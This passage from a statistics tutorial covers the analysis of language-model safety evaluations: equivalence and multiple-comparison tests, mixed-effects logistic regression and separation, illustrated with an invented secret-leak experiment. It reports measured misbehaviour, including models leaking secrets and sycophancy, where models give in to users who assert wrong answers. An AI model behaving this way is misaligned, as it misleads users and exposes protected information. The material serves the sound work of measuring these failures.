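| Claude Sonnet 4.5: 30/320 and 1/320 | 30 | 3.8 to 237 | 5.2 to 175 |
| ChatGPT 5.2: 49/320 and 11/320 | 4.5 | 1.9 to 10.2 | 2.4 to 8.4 |
| Model A (invented): 12/100 and 4/100 | 3.0 | 0.7 to 12.7 | 1.05 to 8.7 |

The shortcut is another form of the overlap rule, since its lower limit exceeds 1 only when the two Wilson intervals don't overlap. Its intervals are too wide, so it does not exaggerate the study's findings, and the intervals for both systems' ratios exclude 1 under either method. For model A, however, the shortcut would hide the effect of the warning. Neither method accounts for the 320 prompts being five wordings of each of 64 scenarios, or for the same scenarios appearing in both groups.

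### Showing that two rates are close

A non-significant result may mean that there is no difference or that the experiment was too small to find one. Suppose model B in the invented experiment leaks on 7 scenarios without the warning and 6 with it, and that 4 scenarios leak only without the warning and 3 only with it. The p-value is 1, but the interval for the fall in the leak rate is −4.2 to 6.2 percentage points, so the warning could be preventing most of model B's leaks or causing several more.

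Two other results from the retraining experiment differ in the same way. GRPO changed the unsafe rate by −0.2 points, with a narrow interval around zero. Evolution strategies changed it by −1.7 points, with an interval of −3.9 to 0.4. Neither change is significant, but the interval for evolution strategies allows for a reduction of about a quarter from the original model's 15.4% unsafe rate. A third method, ESPG, which added a pull towards the original weights, gave a clear reduction of 5.5 points. One significant and one non-significant result do not prove that ESPG works better than evolution strategies, so Latif and colleagues also compared the two directly and found that ESPG's reduction was 3.8 points larger (1.6 to 6.1).

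To claim that two rates are practically the same, a researcher needs an equivalence test. The researcher first fixes a margin, the largest difference that would not matter, say 3 points, and then usually runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level. One tests the hypothesis that the difference is 3 points or more, and the other tests the hypothesis that it is −3 or less. If both tests reject, the rates are equivalent within the margin. This amounts to checking whether the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely between −3 and 3, because each end of a 90% interval corresponds to a one-sided test at 5%.

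Model B's 90% interval is −3.3 to 5.3 points, so it fails the equivalence test. With 1,000 scenarios and the same proportions, the interval would be −0.4 to 2.4 and the test would succeed. With 10,000, the difference would be statistically significant but still within the margin, meaning that the warning would have a real effect that is too small to matter. If only an increase in leaks is a concern, as when a developer replaces one model version with another, the researcher can run just the one-sided test of whether any increase is smaller than the margin.

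The researcher has to set the margin before seeing the results, since anyone can choose one slightly wider than the interval afterwards. The margin should also reflect the leak rate. A margin of five points would allow a 4% leak rate to more than double. Labelling errors make equivalence too easy to show. The judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity shrinks every difference by 15%, so a true difference of 3.5 points would appear as 3.0.

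Kaplan fixes equivalence bounds before testing whether a model's behaviour has drifted. When he detects no drift, he reports how large a change could have gone unnoticed. He also compares two samples from the same unchanged model to see how much apparent drift noise alone can produce.

### Many comparisons

Four models and two conditions make eight cells, or 28 pairs. If none of the true rates differed, testing every pair at the 5% level would give up to 1.4 false alarms on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 76%. Because the pairs share cells, the true chance is probably lower, but still far above 5%.

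Most of the 28 pairs are not worth testing. Four compare the same model with and without the warning, and only these test whether the warning works. Twelve compare two models under the same condition. The other twelve change both the model and the condition, such as model A with the warning against model C without it, so a difference could come from either.

A correction can then cover those four. The simplest, Bonferroni's, divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of making any false claim in the set to at most 5%. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and is never stricter. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with $0.05/m$, the second with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method compares the $k$th smallest p-value with $0.05k/m$, finds the largest $k$ that passes, and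 counts that result and all those before it as significant. This limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false claims among the claims made, to 5% if the tests are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence.

With invented results for all four models, the methods give different answers:

| Model | Discordant split | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
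|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 13–2 | 0.007 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| D | 9–1 | 0.021 | 0.0167 | 0.025 |
| A | 10–2 | 0.039 | 0.025 | 0.0375 |
| B | 4–3 | 1.000 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Without correction, the warning has a significant effect on three models. The effect remains significant on C and D after Benjamini–Hochberg correction, but only on C after Holm correction. Holm suits a small set of claims where any false one would be a serious problem, such as a statement that a safeguard works on each named model. Benjamini–Hochberg is better for screening many conditions to choose which to study further.

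Latif and colleagues note that two of their six comparisons of final answers miss Bonferroni's threshold of 0.0083, with p-values of 0.0090 and 0.0535. The other four are below 0.001. Under Holm's correction, the threshold for 0.0090 would be 0.025, so that result would remain significant. By choosing Bonferroni, they lose a finding and get no stronger guarantee against false positives.

A comparison that the researcher names as the single primary one before the run needs no correction for multiple testing. If the invented plan had named model A's comparison, its p-value of 0.039 would count as significant, and the other three comparisons would be secondary results. The researcher may choose a poor primary comparison, but changing it after the run would again raise the chance of a false positive.

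An exploratory study can also find a pattern and leave the test to a second experiment. Lyu and colleagues did not correct their many comparisons because they were describing patterns. The strongest pattern was the victim's relationship to the speaker, so for each system they built 300 pairs of prompts in which only the description of that relationship differed. ChatGPT 5.2 complied with the intimate version 4.4 times as often as with the other version, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 the ratio was 10.8. They report that McNemar's test supported both differences but do not give the discordant counts. The pairs also came from the first experiment's scenarios, with extra weight on the kinds where a system had already complied, so they are not fully separate evidence. Kaplan was stricter. After a preliminary run pointed him to two kinds of behaviour, he wrote new questions for both and reported results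 only from the new questions.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) is a Python library that automates much of this. It reads a table with one row per answer, and its `compare` function offers McNemar's test, a sign-flip permutation test and a bootstrap test. The function uses the exact version of McNemar's test when there are fewer than 25 discordant items. Each test comes with a bootstrap interval for the paired difference. With no discordant items, that interval would have zero width, so Tango's interval is safer in that case. None of the library's six functions tests equivalence.

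The `multi_compare` function tests every pair of models and applies a Holm or Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Chandrahas used it on nine models' published scores on MMLU's 14,042 questions. After a Holm correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant. The tests were unpaired because only overall scores were public, and he points out that paired tests would probably find more differences. With Benjamini–Hochberg, all 36 differences would be significant, because a simple two-proportion test gives each of the three gaps a p-value below 0.03 and the other 33 pairs differ clearly.

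Entering the eight invented cells as eight "models" would make the function adjust the p-values for all 28 pairwise comparisons. Model C's p-value of 0.007, if it were the smallest, would then miss the threshold of 0.0018. A researcher who planned only the four comparisons of the warning should run `compare` on each and then correct the four p-values together.

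## Mixed-effects logistic models across items, models and conditions

McNemar's test compares two cells, using one answer per item from each. The invented experiment has eight cells, each with five answers per item, so any single test leaves out most of the data. A mixed-effects logistic model is a regression for 0/1 outcomes that covers all 4,000 of them in one equation, adding fixed and random effects on the log-odds scale. A fixed effect is a coefficient for a named level, such as model A or the warning. A random effect is the deviation of one item or model from the average. The regression treats these deviations as draws from a distribution and estimates that distribution's spread.

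### Building the equation term by term

If all scenarios were equally hard, the log-odds of a leak would depend only on the language model and the condition. For model $m$ they would be $\alpha_m+\delta_m x$, where $x$ is 0 without the warning and 1 with it. The term $\alpha_m$ is the model's log-odds without the warning, and $\delta_m$ is the change the warning makes. Each of the four models has its own $\delta_m$, so the warning can work better on some than on others. Statisticians call this an interaction between condition and model.

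Scenarios vary in difficulty, so the equation needs a random intercept $u_i$ for each scenario. A positive $u_i$ raises the log-odds of a leak on scenario $i$ for every model under both conditions.

The warning may also help more in some scenarios than in others. For example, it might stop leaks to strangers but do little when the user poses as the secret's owner. A random slope $v_i$ allows for this by making the warning's effect on scenario $i$ equal to $\delta_m+v_i$.

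The last term is there because language models have their own weak spots. Model A may leak whenever the user claims to be a lawyer, while model B does not. Model A's ten answers to such a scenario then have more in common than the scenario's general difficulty. An item-by-model intercept $w_{im}$ accounts for this. The full equation is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha_m+\delta_m x+u_i+v_i x+w_{im}$$

where $p$ is the probability that model $m$ leaks on item $i$ in the given condition. The deviations $u_i$, $v_i$ and $w_{im}$ come from normal distributions centred on zero. In lme4, a widely used package for the programming language R, the equation becomes

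```
glmer(leak ~ condition * model + (1 + condition | item) + (1 | item:model),
      data = answers, family = binomial)
```

The terms before the brackets are the fixed effects, and the asterisk adds their interaction. The first bracket gives each item its own intercept and slope for the condition, and the second gives each pair of item and model its own intercept. The fit estimates 12 numbers: eight fixed effects, the standard deviations of the three kinds of deviation, and the correlation between $u_i$ and $v_i$.

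By default, R uses the first model as the reference level, so the coefficient labelled "condition" is the warning's effect on model A alone. It is easy to mistake for the warning's average effect across all four models. The interaction coefficients show how much the effect on B, C and D differs from the effect on A.

### The typical item and the average over items

Suppose the invented fit gives model A an intercept of −3.0 and a warning effect of −1.7, and the scenarios' deviations for model A, $u_i+w_{iA}$, have a standard deviation of 2. Their variance is then 4. Because variances add, 3 of this might come from difficulty that all models share and 1 from difficulty specific to model A. For now, assume the warning has the same effect on every scenario.

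A typical scenario has a deviation of zero. Its log-odds are −3.0, which corresponds to a leak rate of $1/(1+e^{3})$, or 4.7%. That is far below the 12% that model A leaked in the data, and the reason is the shape of the logistic curve:

| Scenario's deviation (log-odds) | Leak rate without warning | Leak rate with warning |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| −2 | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 0 (typical) | 4.7% | 0.9% |
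| +2 | 26.9% | 6.3% |
| +4 | 73.1% | 33.2% |
| Average over all scenarios | 13.0% | 4.1% |

A scenario two units harder than the typical one leaks 22 points more often, but a scenario two units easier can leak only 4 points less often, because its rate is already close to zero. The hard scenarios therefore pull the average well above the typical rate. To get the average, one weights the leak rate at every possible deviation $s$ by how common that deviation is:

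$$\bar p=\int\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha+\delta x+s)}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-s^2/2\sigma^2}\,ds$$

With $\sigma$ = 2, this is 13.0% without the warning and 4.1% with it. The integral has no simple formula, but a computer can approximate it by summing over a fine grid or by averaging the rates from 100,000 random deviations.

The odds ratio changes in the same way. For a given scenario, the warning multiplies the odds of a leak by $e^{-1.7}$, or 0.18, which is a 5.5-fold reduction. The odds ratio between the two average rates is about 0.28, a 3.5-fold reduction. Statisticians call the first a conditional effect and the second a marginal one. Both appeared in the first answers, where the discordant scenarios gave a within-item odds ratio of 5 and the overall rates gave 3.3.

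Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. An engineer who wants to know what the warning does to a particular conversation needs the conditional effect, while a company that wants to know how many leaks to expect needs the average rates. Reporting "a 4.7% leak rate" from the intercept would understate model A's leaks by nearly two thirds.

An interaction also depends on the scale, because equal steps in log-odds can be unequal in percentage points. If a leakier model had an intercept of −1.0 and the same warning effect as model A, −1.7, the two models would show no interaction on the log-odds scale. But the warning would cut the leakier model's average leak rate by 20 points, from 35% to 15%, compared with 9 points for model A. It is safer to also compare the falls in percentage points before claiming that a safeguard works equally well everywhere.

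The random slope describes how much the warning's effect varies between scenarios. If the slopes have a standard deviation of 0.8, the effect lies between −3.3 and −0.1 on about 95% of scenarios. The warning would then almost eliminate leaks on some scenarios and have almost no effect on others. The average effect doesn't show this variation. If these differences are unrelated to how hard a scenario is, they also raise the average leak rate with the warning from 4.1% to 4.7%.

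### Intraclass correlation on two scales

A logistic model is equivalent to a hidden score that produces a leak whenever it is above zero. The score is the sum of the fixed and random effects and some noise from a logistic distribution, which has a variance of $\pi^2/3$, or 3.29. On this log-odds scale, the intraclass correlation between two answers by model A to the same scenario is

$$\frac{4}{4+3.29}=0.55$$

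Answers by different models to the same scenario share only the variance of 3, so their correlation is 3/7.29, or 0.41.

On the 0/1 scale, the same coefficients give a much lower intraclass correlation. Model A's leak probabilities have a variance of 0.035 across scenarios, and a single outcome has a variance of 0.13 × 0.87, or 0.113. The intraclass correlation is therefore 0.31, close to the 0.30 calculated directly from pairs of answers. With the warning it falls to 0.21, although it is still 0.55 on the log-odds scale, because leak probabilities can differ less between scenarios when nearly all outcomes are zeros.

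The design effect formula uses the 0/1 value. Entering 0.55 instead would give a design effect of 3.2 rather than 2.2 for five repeats, and reduce the effective sample size of model A's 500 answers from 227 to 156.

### How the computer fits the regression

Nobody observes the deviations, so the regression cannot use them directly. It instead calculates how probable the data would be on average over all the values that the deviations could take. For one cell, the probability of a particular series of five answers with $k$ leaks is

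$$L_i=\int p(s)^{k}\,\bigl(1-p(s)\bigr)^{5-k}\,\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-s^2/2\sigma^2}\,ds$$

where $p(s)$ is the leak rate of a scenario with deviation $s$. The likelihood is the product of these probabilities over all items, and the fitting software searches for the coefficients and standard deviations that make it largest.

With an intercept of −3.0 and a standard deviation of 2, the integral gives a probability of 0.66 that a scenario has no leaks in five answers. If every scenario leaked 13% of the time, that probability would be 0.50. Across 100 scenarios, the model predicts 66 with no leaks, 18 with one leak and 4 with four or five leaks. The invented data contain 67, 19 and 4.

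In the full regression, each item has six deviations ($u_i$, $v_i$ and one $w_{im}$ for each language model), so the likelihood is a product of 100 six-dimensional integrals. Calculating them exactly would be slow, so by default lme4 approximates each one using a bell curve centred on the most probable deviations.

### Partial pooling

The regression estimates each scenario's leak rate as a value between its observed rate and the overall rate of 12%. Statisticians call this partial pooling or shrinkage. The observed rate alone is a poor guide, because a scenario that leaks five times out of five should not be expected to leak every time. Using the overall rate for every scenario would be just as bad, since the scenarios clearly differ. With the invented coefficients, a scenario that leaks in all five of model A's answers has an estimated leak rate of 78%, and one that leaks in none of them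 has a rate of 4.6%. More repeats would move each estimate closer to the scenario's observed rate. The full regression would also use the scenario's results with the other models and with the warning.

Giving each item its own fixed coefficient works badly when there are few answers per item, although it avoids assuming a normal distribution. Two thirds of the invented scenarios have no leaks in model A's five answers without the warning, so their estimated log-odds in that cell would be minus infinity. Separate coefficients also exaggerate the effect of the warning. Fitted to model A's first answers, with one answer per scenario in each condition, they would square the within-item odds ratio, from 5 to 25.

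Another problem with using fixed effects for combinations is the number of coefficients, since the invented experiment has 400 pairs of item and model. *DEPART* (2026), a study of how language models' performance differs between languages, covered 7 models, about 18 benchmarks and 54 languages. It used random effects for the pairwise combinations because hundreds of fixed effects would have fitted noise and given unstable estimates.

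### From coefficients to rates with intervals

Suppose the invented intercept has a standard error of 0.35. Its 95% interval is then −3.7 to −2.3, which converts to leak rates of 2.4% to 9.0%. This interval is valid for the typical scenario, but a reader would probably take it as the interval for model A's leak rate, and it excludes the 12% in the data. This mistake is easy to make in R because lme4's `predict` function returns the typical rate when called with `type = "response"` and `re.form = NA`.

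An interval for the average rate has to account for uncertainty in both the intercept and the standard deviation. The two are linked, so the data can determine the average much better than either number alone. For example, an intercept of −3.4 with a standard deviation of 2.4 gives an average rate of 12.7%, almost the same as the 13.0% from −3.0 and 2. One method draws many sets of coefficients and standard deviations from their joint distribution, calculates the average rates for each set, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Another resamples whole items, refits the regression each time and recalculates the rates. With either method, subtracting the two average rates within each draw or resample gives an interval for the fall in leaks, here estimated at 8.9 points.

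These rates are averages over the population of scenarios. If the claim is only about the 100 scenarios, the researcher averages the estimated rates for those scenarios instead of integrating over the normal distribution.

Keller and colleagues compared this approach with ordinary averages of question scores, using simulated data and 22 language models' answers to three public benchmarks (GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite). The two methods gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy, but the mixed-effects model's intervals were narrower on GPQA-Diamond. According to NIST, this gain requires additional assumptions about the data and applies when the model is well specified. A narrower interval is an improvement only if it still contains the true value 95% of the time. If a few leak scenarios are far worse than a normal distribution would predict, the average rate from the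 regression could be off, while an average of item scores would not depend on the assumption of normality.

The fitted model also provides information that averages cannot, such as an estimate of each question's difficulty. Keller and colleagues' estimates showed that chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the 22 models, and that difficulty had little relation to the labels the question writers had assigned. In a leak experiment, the same kind of estimate would show which scenarios provoke the most leaks. A scenario with an extreme value is worth rechecking because its labels may be wrong.

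Two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard show why the spread of results matters as well as the average. The tested models scored roughly 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which asks about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. Compared with "Formal Fallacies", results on "Penguins in a Table" varied less across repeats of the same question and more between questions. More repeats would therefore help more with "Formal Fallacies", and more questions would help more with "Penguins in a Table".

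### Named models or a population of models

The equation above treats the four language models as fixed, so its conclusions are about A, B, C and D. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) had language models answer yes-or-no questions about 200 research papers. It also treated the models as fixed effects, along with the questions, and treated the papers as random. Fixed effects for the models suited its aim, which was to find out whether particular models differed from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. It found no strong evidence that four of the other models differed from Gemini, but this does not show that they were equivalent to it.

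A researcher who wants to know whether warnings reduce leaks in language models generally could make the models random too:

```
leak ~ condition + (1 + condition | item) + (1 + condition | model) + (1 | item:model)
```

Items and models are crossed here, since every item is paired with every model. The likelihood no longer splits into one integral per item, because a model's deviation affects its answers to all 100 scenarios.

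Generalising beyond the tested models widens the interval. In the first answers, the warning reduced leaks by 8 points for model A, 1 for B, 11 for C and 8 for D, an average of 7. If the claim covers only these four models, the interval for that average is about 3.8 to 10.2 points. If the four are treated as a random sample of models, the interval must be calculated from the spread of the four reductions, which gives 0.2 to 13.8. (Both calculations ignore that the models answered the same scenarios.) More scenarios would narrow the first interval but would have little effect on the second, because most of its width comes from having only four models.

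Four models are also too few to estimate precisely how much models differ. Even if the researcher knew each model's log-odds exactly, the 95% interval for the standard deviation between models would run from 0.57 to 3.7 times the estimate.

Adding more models does not entirely solve the problem, because the models in a study are not a random sample. Companies decide what to release, build new versions from old ones and train on much of the same text. Researchers then choose models that are popular, affordable or easy to run. Four of the six models in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* are versions of Gemma 3, so the six provide less evidence about models in general than six unrelated models would.

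*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) fits mixed-effects logistic models to AI agents' results on 22 benchmarks, with random effects for tasks, models and scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools). It treats the models as a sample of the frontier models represented in its data. One of its datasets contains 54 models, but counts the same model at two reasoning-effort settings as two. This is reasonable for measuring how stable leaderboard rankings are, which is the paper's purpose, but such entries are not independent draws.

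Their results also show that the reliability of a ranking depends on what is ranked. On a scale from 0 to 1, reliability was at least 0.94 when each entry was a particular model with a particular scaffold. It ranged from 0.15 to 0.84 when they ranked the underlying models and treated the scaffold as a source of error. Similarly, if the invented experiment tests each model with only one system prompt, its conclusions apply only to the model with that prompt, however the regression treats the models.

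### From the fixed-effect fallacy to random slopes

Psychologists faced the question of what to treat as random long before language models existed. In 1973, Herbert Clark criticized researchers who tested a few dozen words on a group of people and drew conclusions about the language as a whole. Their statistics accounted for variation between people but not between words, so a result could depend on the words they happened to choose. He called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. For many years, researchers responded with one analysis across participants and another across items, and had to decide what to conclude if only one was significant.

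In 2008, Harald Baayen, Doug Davidson and Douglas Bates showed how to include crossed random effects for subjects and items in a single regression. In the same year, Florian Jaeger argued for logistic versions when outcomes are yes or no. Methods that treat percentages as ordinary measurements can, like the textbook interval, give limits outside 0% to 100%. *Mirror symmetry and aging*, a study of visual perception, gives this as one reason for following his advice. The older methods also assume equal variance in every condition, and *The Effect of Salience on Chinese Pun Comprehension* notes that yes-or-no data violate this assumption. Model A's outcomes, for example, have a variance of 0.106 at a leak rate of 12% and 0.038 at 4%.

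Prompts in these experiments correspond to the words in Clark's argument. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) extends the argument to repeated answers to the same prompt. A researcher who treats one answer as representative of a prompt may attribute a difference to the prompt's wording when it is due to random variation between answers.

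Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 school maths problems from a public benchmark, made 50 variants of each by changing names and numbers, and tested 25 language models. Scores were consistently lower on the variants, and the researchers concluded that the models lack genuine reasoning. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the models with a random intercept for each original problem. Only 8 models' scores changed significantly. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, and after adding number size as a fixed effect, the change was no longer significant for half of those 8.

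The reanalysis weakens the claim about individual models, but the other 12 may still have been affected, since 100 original problems may be too few to detect a modest drop. Długosz and colleagues also fitted each model separately. Testing whether scores fall on average across models would need a joint regression, which might well find a significant drop even if most of the separate tests do not.

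Researchers broadly agree on using random intercepts but disagree about random slopes. *Apparent Talker Variability and Speaking Style Similarity Can Enhance Comprehension*, a study of how people understand accented speech, reports that some researchers add as many random slopes as possible, while others add only those that improve the model's fit.

Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013) argue in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* for using the maximal random-effects structure that the design justifies. If the warning's effect varies between scenarios but the regression includes only random intercepts, it treats every answer as evidence about one constant effect. Its intervals are then too narrow for claims about new scenarios, and false positives become more common. According to the summary in *Specifying the Random Effect Structure in Linear Mixed Effect Models*, regressions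 with only random intercepts did worse in the 2013 simulations on false positives, power and choosing the right model.

Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, reply that this protection can reduce statistical power. They simulated experiments in which 50 people responded to 20 items under two conditions, and fitted five regressions of different complexity to each. When the true effect did not vary between people or items, power fell as the regressions became more complex. They recommend starting with the full structure and removing terms until the fit becomes significantly worse. They use a significance threshold of 0.2 instead of the usual 0.05 so that the procedure doesn't discard useful terms too readily.

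The number of variances and correlations grows with the square of the number of random effects, as *How Well Can Saliency Models Predict Fixation Selection in Scenes* points out. If each invented item had its own deviation in all eight cells, with every correlation between them, the regression would have to estimate 36 variances and correlations from only 100 items.

Both sets of simulations used continuous outcomes such as reaction times. A yes-or-no outcome carries less information, and rare leaks carry less still, so slopes are probably harder to estimate in a leak experiment than these studies suggest. But a slope can be hard to estimate without being zero, and the warning's effect is the main result, so leaving out its slope by item would be a risky way to gain power. It would be better to remove the correlation between intercepts and slopes. In that case, the condition should be coded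 as −½ and +½, as in Matuschek and colleagues' simulations. With 0 and 1 coding, removing the correlation would force the estimated variation between scenarios to be at least as large with the warning as without it.

Testing the interaction requires another random slope. *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models* (Barr, 2013) quotes the guideline that a test of an interaction needs a matching random slope if every item appears in all the combinations, as every scenario does in the invented experiment. A claim that the warning works better on model C than on model B therefore has to allow for scenarios on which it happens to work unusually well with C. Replacing `(1 | item:model)` with `(1 + condition | item:model)` does this. The five repeats make it possible to estimate this variation between scenarios. With one answer per combination, it could not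 be distinguished from the randomness of the answers, which is why *DEPART* omits its three-way term and Hardy and colleagues cannot separate theirs.

These decisions belong in the analysis plan. A researcher who fits several regressions and reports the one with the smallest p-value has in effect run several tests. The plan also has to cover what to do if the chosen regression does not converge.

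### A regression for sycophantic reasoning

*Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) gives a full example of such a regression in safety research. It studies sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user against the evidence, in five language models that reason about images. The researchers first recorded which of 462 questions each model answered correctly. A user then asserted a wrong answer in one of five ways, either together with the question or after the model had answered. Two of the five models also judged whether the reasoning gave in to the user, and a third broke ties.

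The analysis covered 13,548 labels on 388 items. The fixed effects were model, dataset, type of pressure and timing, with interactions between timing and each of the other three. The random intercept for item had a variance of 2.745 on the log-odds scale. The intraclass correlation is therefore 2.745/(2.745 + 3.29), or 45%, so pressure changed the models' answers much more often on some questions than on others.

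The two kinds of odds ratio differ widely in these data. When the pressure came with the question, a flat statement such as "The answer is B" made models give in more often than a user saying they were absolutely convinced. The regression gives an odds ratio of 14.6, with an interval from 11.5 to 18.4, but the observed rates of giving in, 56.9% and 24.6%, correspond to an odds ratio of only 4.1. Averaging over items would by itself reduce 14.6 to about 6, and averaging over models and datasets with very different rates accounts for the rest. Islam and colleagues warn that the odds ratios are comparisons within an item and that readers cannot recover them from the average rates. The same caution applies to *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), which reports odds ratios from regressions with a random intercept for each prompt.

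Interactions also matter, because the effect of the kind of pressure can depend on when it is applied. When the pressure came with the question, a user who claimed authority was more persuasive than one who appealed to what other people think, with an odds ratio of 1.47 (1.09 to 1.97). The order reversed after the model had already answered, with an odds ratio of 0.49 (0.35 to 0.69). Pooling the two settings gives 0.85 (0.68 to 1.06), which would suggest that the two kinds of pressure hardly differ.

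The regression leaves out some terms that the invented one includes. It has no interaction between model and type of pressure, although the order of authority and social pressure was reversed for two of the five models when the pressure came with the question. It also has no item-by-model intercept or random slopes, so it treats a model's answers to the same question (up to ten) as correlated only through the question's general difficulty. Its intervals for odds ratios are probably too narrow for claims about new questions. The intervals for the rates are safer because Islam and colleagues calculated them by resampling whole items.

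They also checked whether the results depended on wording by writing three more versions of each type of pressure and letting the effect vary between versions. The spread between types of pressure was 2.1 times the spread between versions of the same type. Flat statements and appeals to authority still clearly had the largest effects, but the order of the weaker types was only partly certain. This check isn't possible in the invented experiment, which has only one wording of the warning. If the researcher wrote ten warnings and assigned them across the scenarios, a random effect for wording would show how much of the 8.9-point fall depends on the exact words.

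## When the mixed model cannot be fitted or trusted

The full regression for the invented experiment estimates 12 numbers, and there may be too few leaks to estimate them all reliably. The software sometimes prints a warning, but it can also return a normal-looking table in which one coefficient is −18 with a standard error of 2,200.

### A cell with no leaks

The usual cause of such a coefficient is a cell without leaks. Suppose the warning had stopped all of model A's leaks, so that its first answers contained 12 leaks in 100 without the warning and none in 100 with it. If $\eta$ is the log-odds of a leak with the warning, the probability of 100 clean answers is

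$$(1+e^{\eta})^{-100}$$

This probability keeps rising as $\eta$ falls, so the best-fitting value is minus infinity. A cell with only leaks pushes the log-odds to plus infinity in the same way. Statisticians call this separation. The software searches for a maximum that doesn't exist and gives up when further steps barely improve the fit. The results depend on where it stops:

| Log-odds with warning at the stop | Probability of 100 clean answers | Estimated effect | Standard error | Wald p-value |
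|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 51% | −3.0 | 1.3 | 0.02 |
| −10 | 99.5% | −8.0 | 15 | 0.59 |
| −20 | 100% | −18.0 | 2,200 | 0.99 |

The Wald p-value, which most regression tables show, comes from dividing the estimate by its standard error. The standard error depends on how sharply the likelihood curves at the estimate. When the estimate is very far from zero, the likelihood around it is almost flat, so the standard error grows much faster than the coefficient. A warning that stopped every leak then appears to have no significant effect.

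A likelihood-ratio test avoids this problem because it compares how well the regression fits with and without the effect. Here it gives a p-value of 0.00003 if we treat the two sets of answers as independent. The exact McNemar test takes the pairing into account. The paired outcomes differed in 12 scenarios, all in favour of the warning, which gives a p-value of 2/4,096, or about 0.0005.

One empty cell can make several coefficients diverge. If the cell belongs to model A and A is the reference model, the coefficients for B, C and D measure how their warning effects differ from A's, so all three go to plus infinity, even if B, C and D have plenty of leaks. With a different reference model, only A's coefficient diverges.

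A table of leaks in every cell reveals most cases of separation, but it can miss separation caused by a combination of several predictors. *The Geometry of Existence and Uniqueness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2026) detects it with a linear program that checks whether the likelihood can keep rising in some direction. In its example, a survey of 300 people in Austria about sharing health data, merging two answer categories did not remove the separation. Large coefficients can also have other causes. *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall* (2026) gives an example of a regression whose output looks like separation when there is none.

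Dropping a group with no harmful outcomes can leave an odds ratio almost unchanged but alter the average difference in percentage points. *Lumen-bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for language models that use tools, omitted three models with no violations from its regression, leaving 174,928 observations from 27 models. A neutral prompt, compared with one about ethics, multiplied the odds of a violation by 11.5 (6.5 to 20.1). The three omitted models carry almost no information about that odds ratio, because each would have its own coefficient and had no violations under either prompt. Their difference in percentage points is zero, so including them would make the average difference across all 30 models a tenth smaller than across the 27.

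### Penalties and priors

*Adressing Separation* (2026), which studies dropout from vocational training, traces the infinite estimates to a likelihood whose slope never reaches zero. David Firth's 1993 correction adds a penalty to the log-likelihood:

$$\log L(\beta)+\tfrac12\log\det I(\beta)$$

Here $\beta$ is the set of coefficients and $I(\beta)$ is the information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine them. As a coefficient goes to infinity, the information falls to zero and the penalty grows without limit, so the best estimate is finite.

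For two cells, Firth's correction has the same effect as adding half a leak and half a non-leak to each cell. Model A's rates become 12.4% and 0.5%, and the warning's effect is −3.3, with a standard error of 1.5. The Wald interval is still rough because the likelihood is lopsided. The Wald test gives a p-value of 0.02, while a likelihood-ratio test with the same penalty gives 0.0001. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) uses Firth's correction because some language models chose the safe option in every run. It reports Wald intervals for those regressions and uses a bootstrap for its main comparisons.

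In a mixed-effects regression, the estimated variances can also be zero or infinite. In *Maximum softly-penalized likelihood for mixed effects logistic regression*, Sterzinger and Kosmidis (2022) add one penalty for the fixed effects and another for the variances. They prove that the resulting estimates are always finite and that the estimated variances are never zero.

A Bayesian analysis can use a weakly informative prior, which rules out absurd values but still allows a wide range. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations written by one language model help another judge energy forecasts. Their Bayesian regressions gave each fixed effect a normal prior centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1.5 on the log-odds scale.

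With no leaks, the width of the prior matters a great deal. The next table holds model A's leak rate without the warning at 12% and varies the prior for the warning's effect:

| Standard deviation of the prior | Median leak rate with warning | Upper end of 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.0% | 3.6% |
| 2.5 | 0.4% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 0.06% | 1.6% |

The widest prior gives the most optimistic answer, although it looks the most cautious. On the log-odds scale, it puts much of its weight on leak rates far below 1%, which are consistent with 100 clean answers. Wilson's upper limit for the same data is 3.7%. If 4 of the 100 answers had leaked, widening the prior from 1.5 to 5 would only lower the estimate from about 4.5% to 4.0%. Researchers who report a Bayesian result for an empty cell should therefore show it under more than one prior.

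### Variances of zero and infinity

A fit is singular when it estimates a random-effect variance at zero or a correlation at exactly 1 or −1. Suppose model A leaks in 20 of 500 answers with the warning. If the answers were independent, an experiment would have 1.6 pairs of leaks from the same scenario on average, and about a fifth of experiments would have none. Without such pairs, leaks are more evenly spread across scenarios than chance predicts. The variance between scenarios can't be negative, so the regression estimates it as zero.

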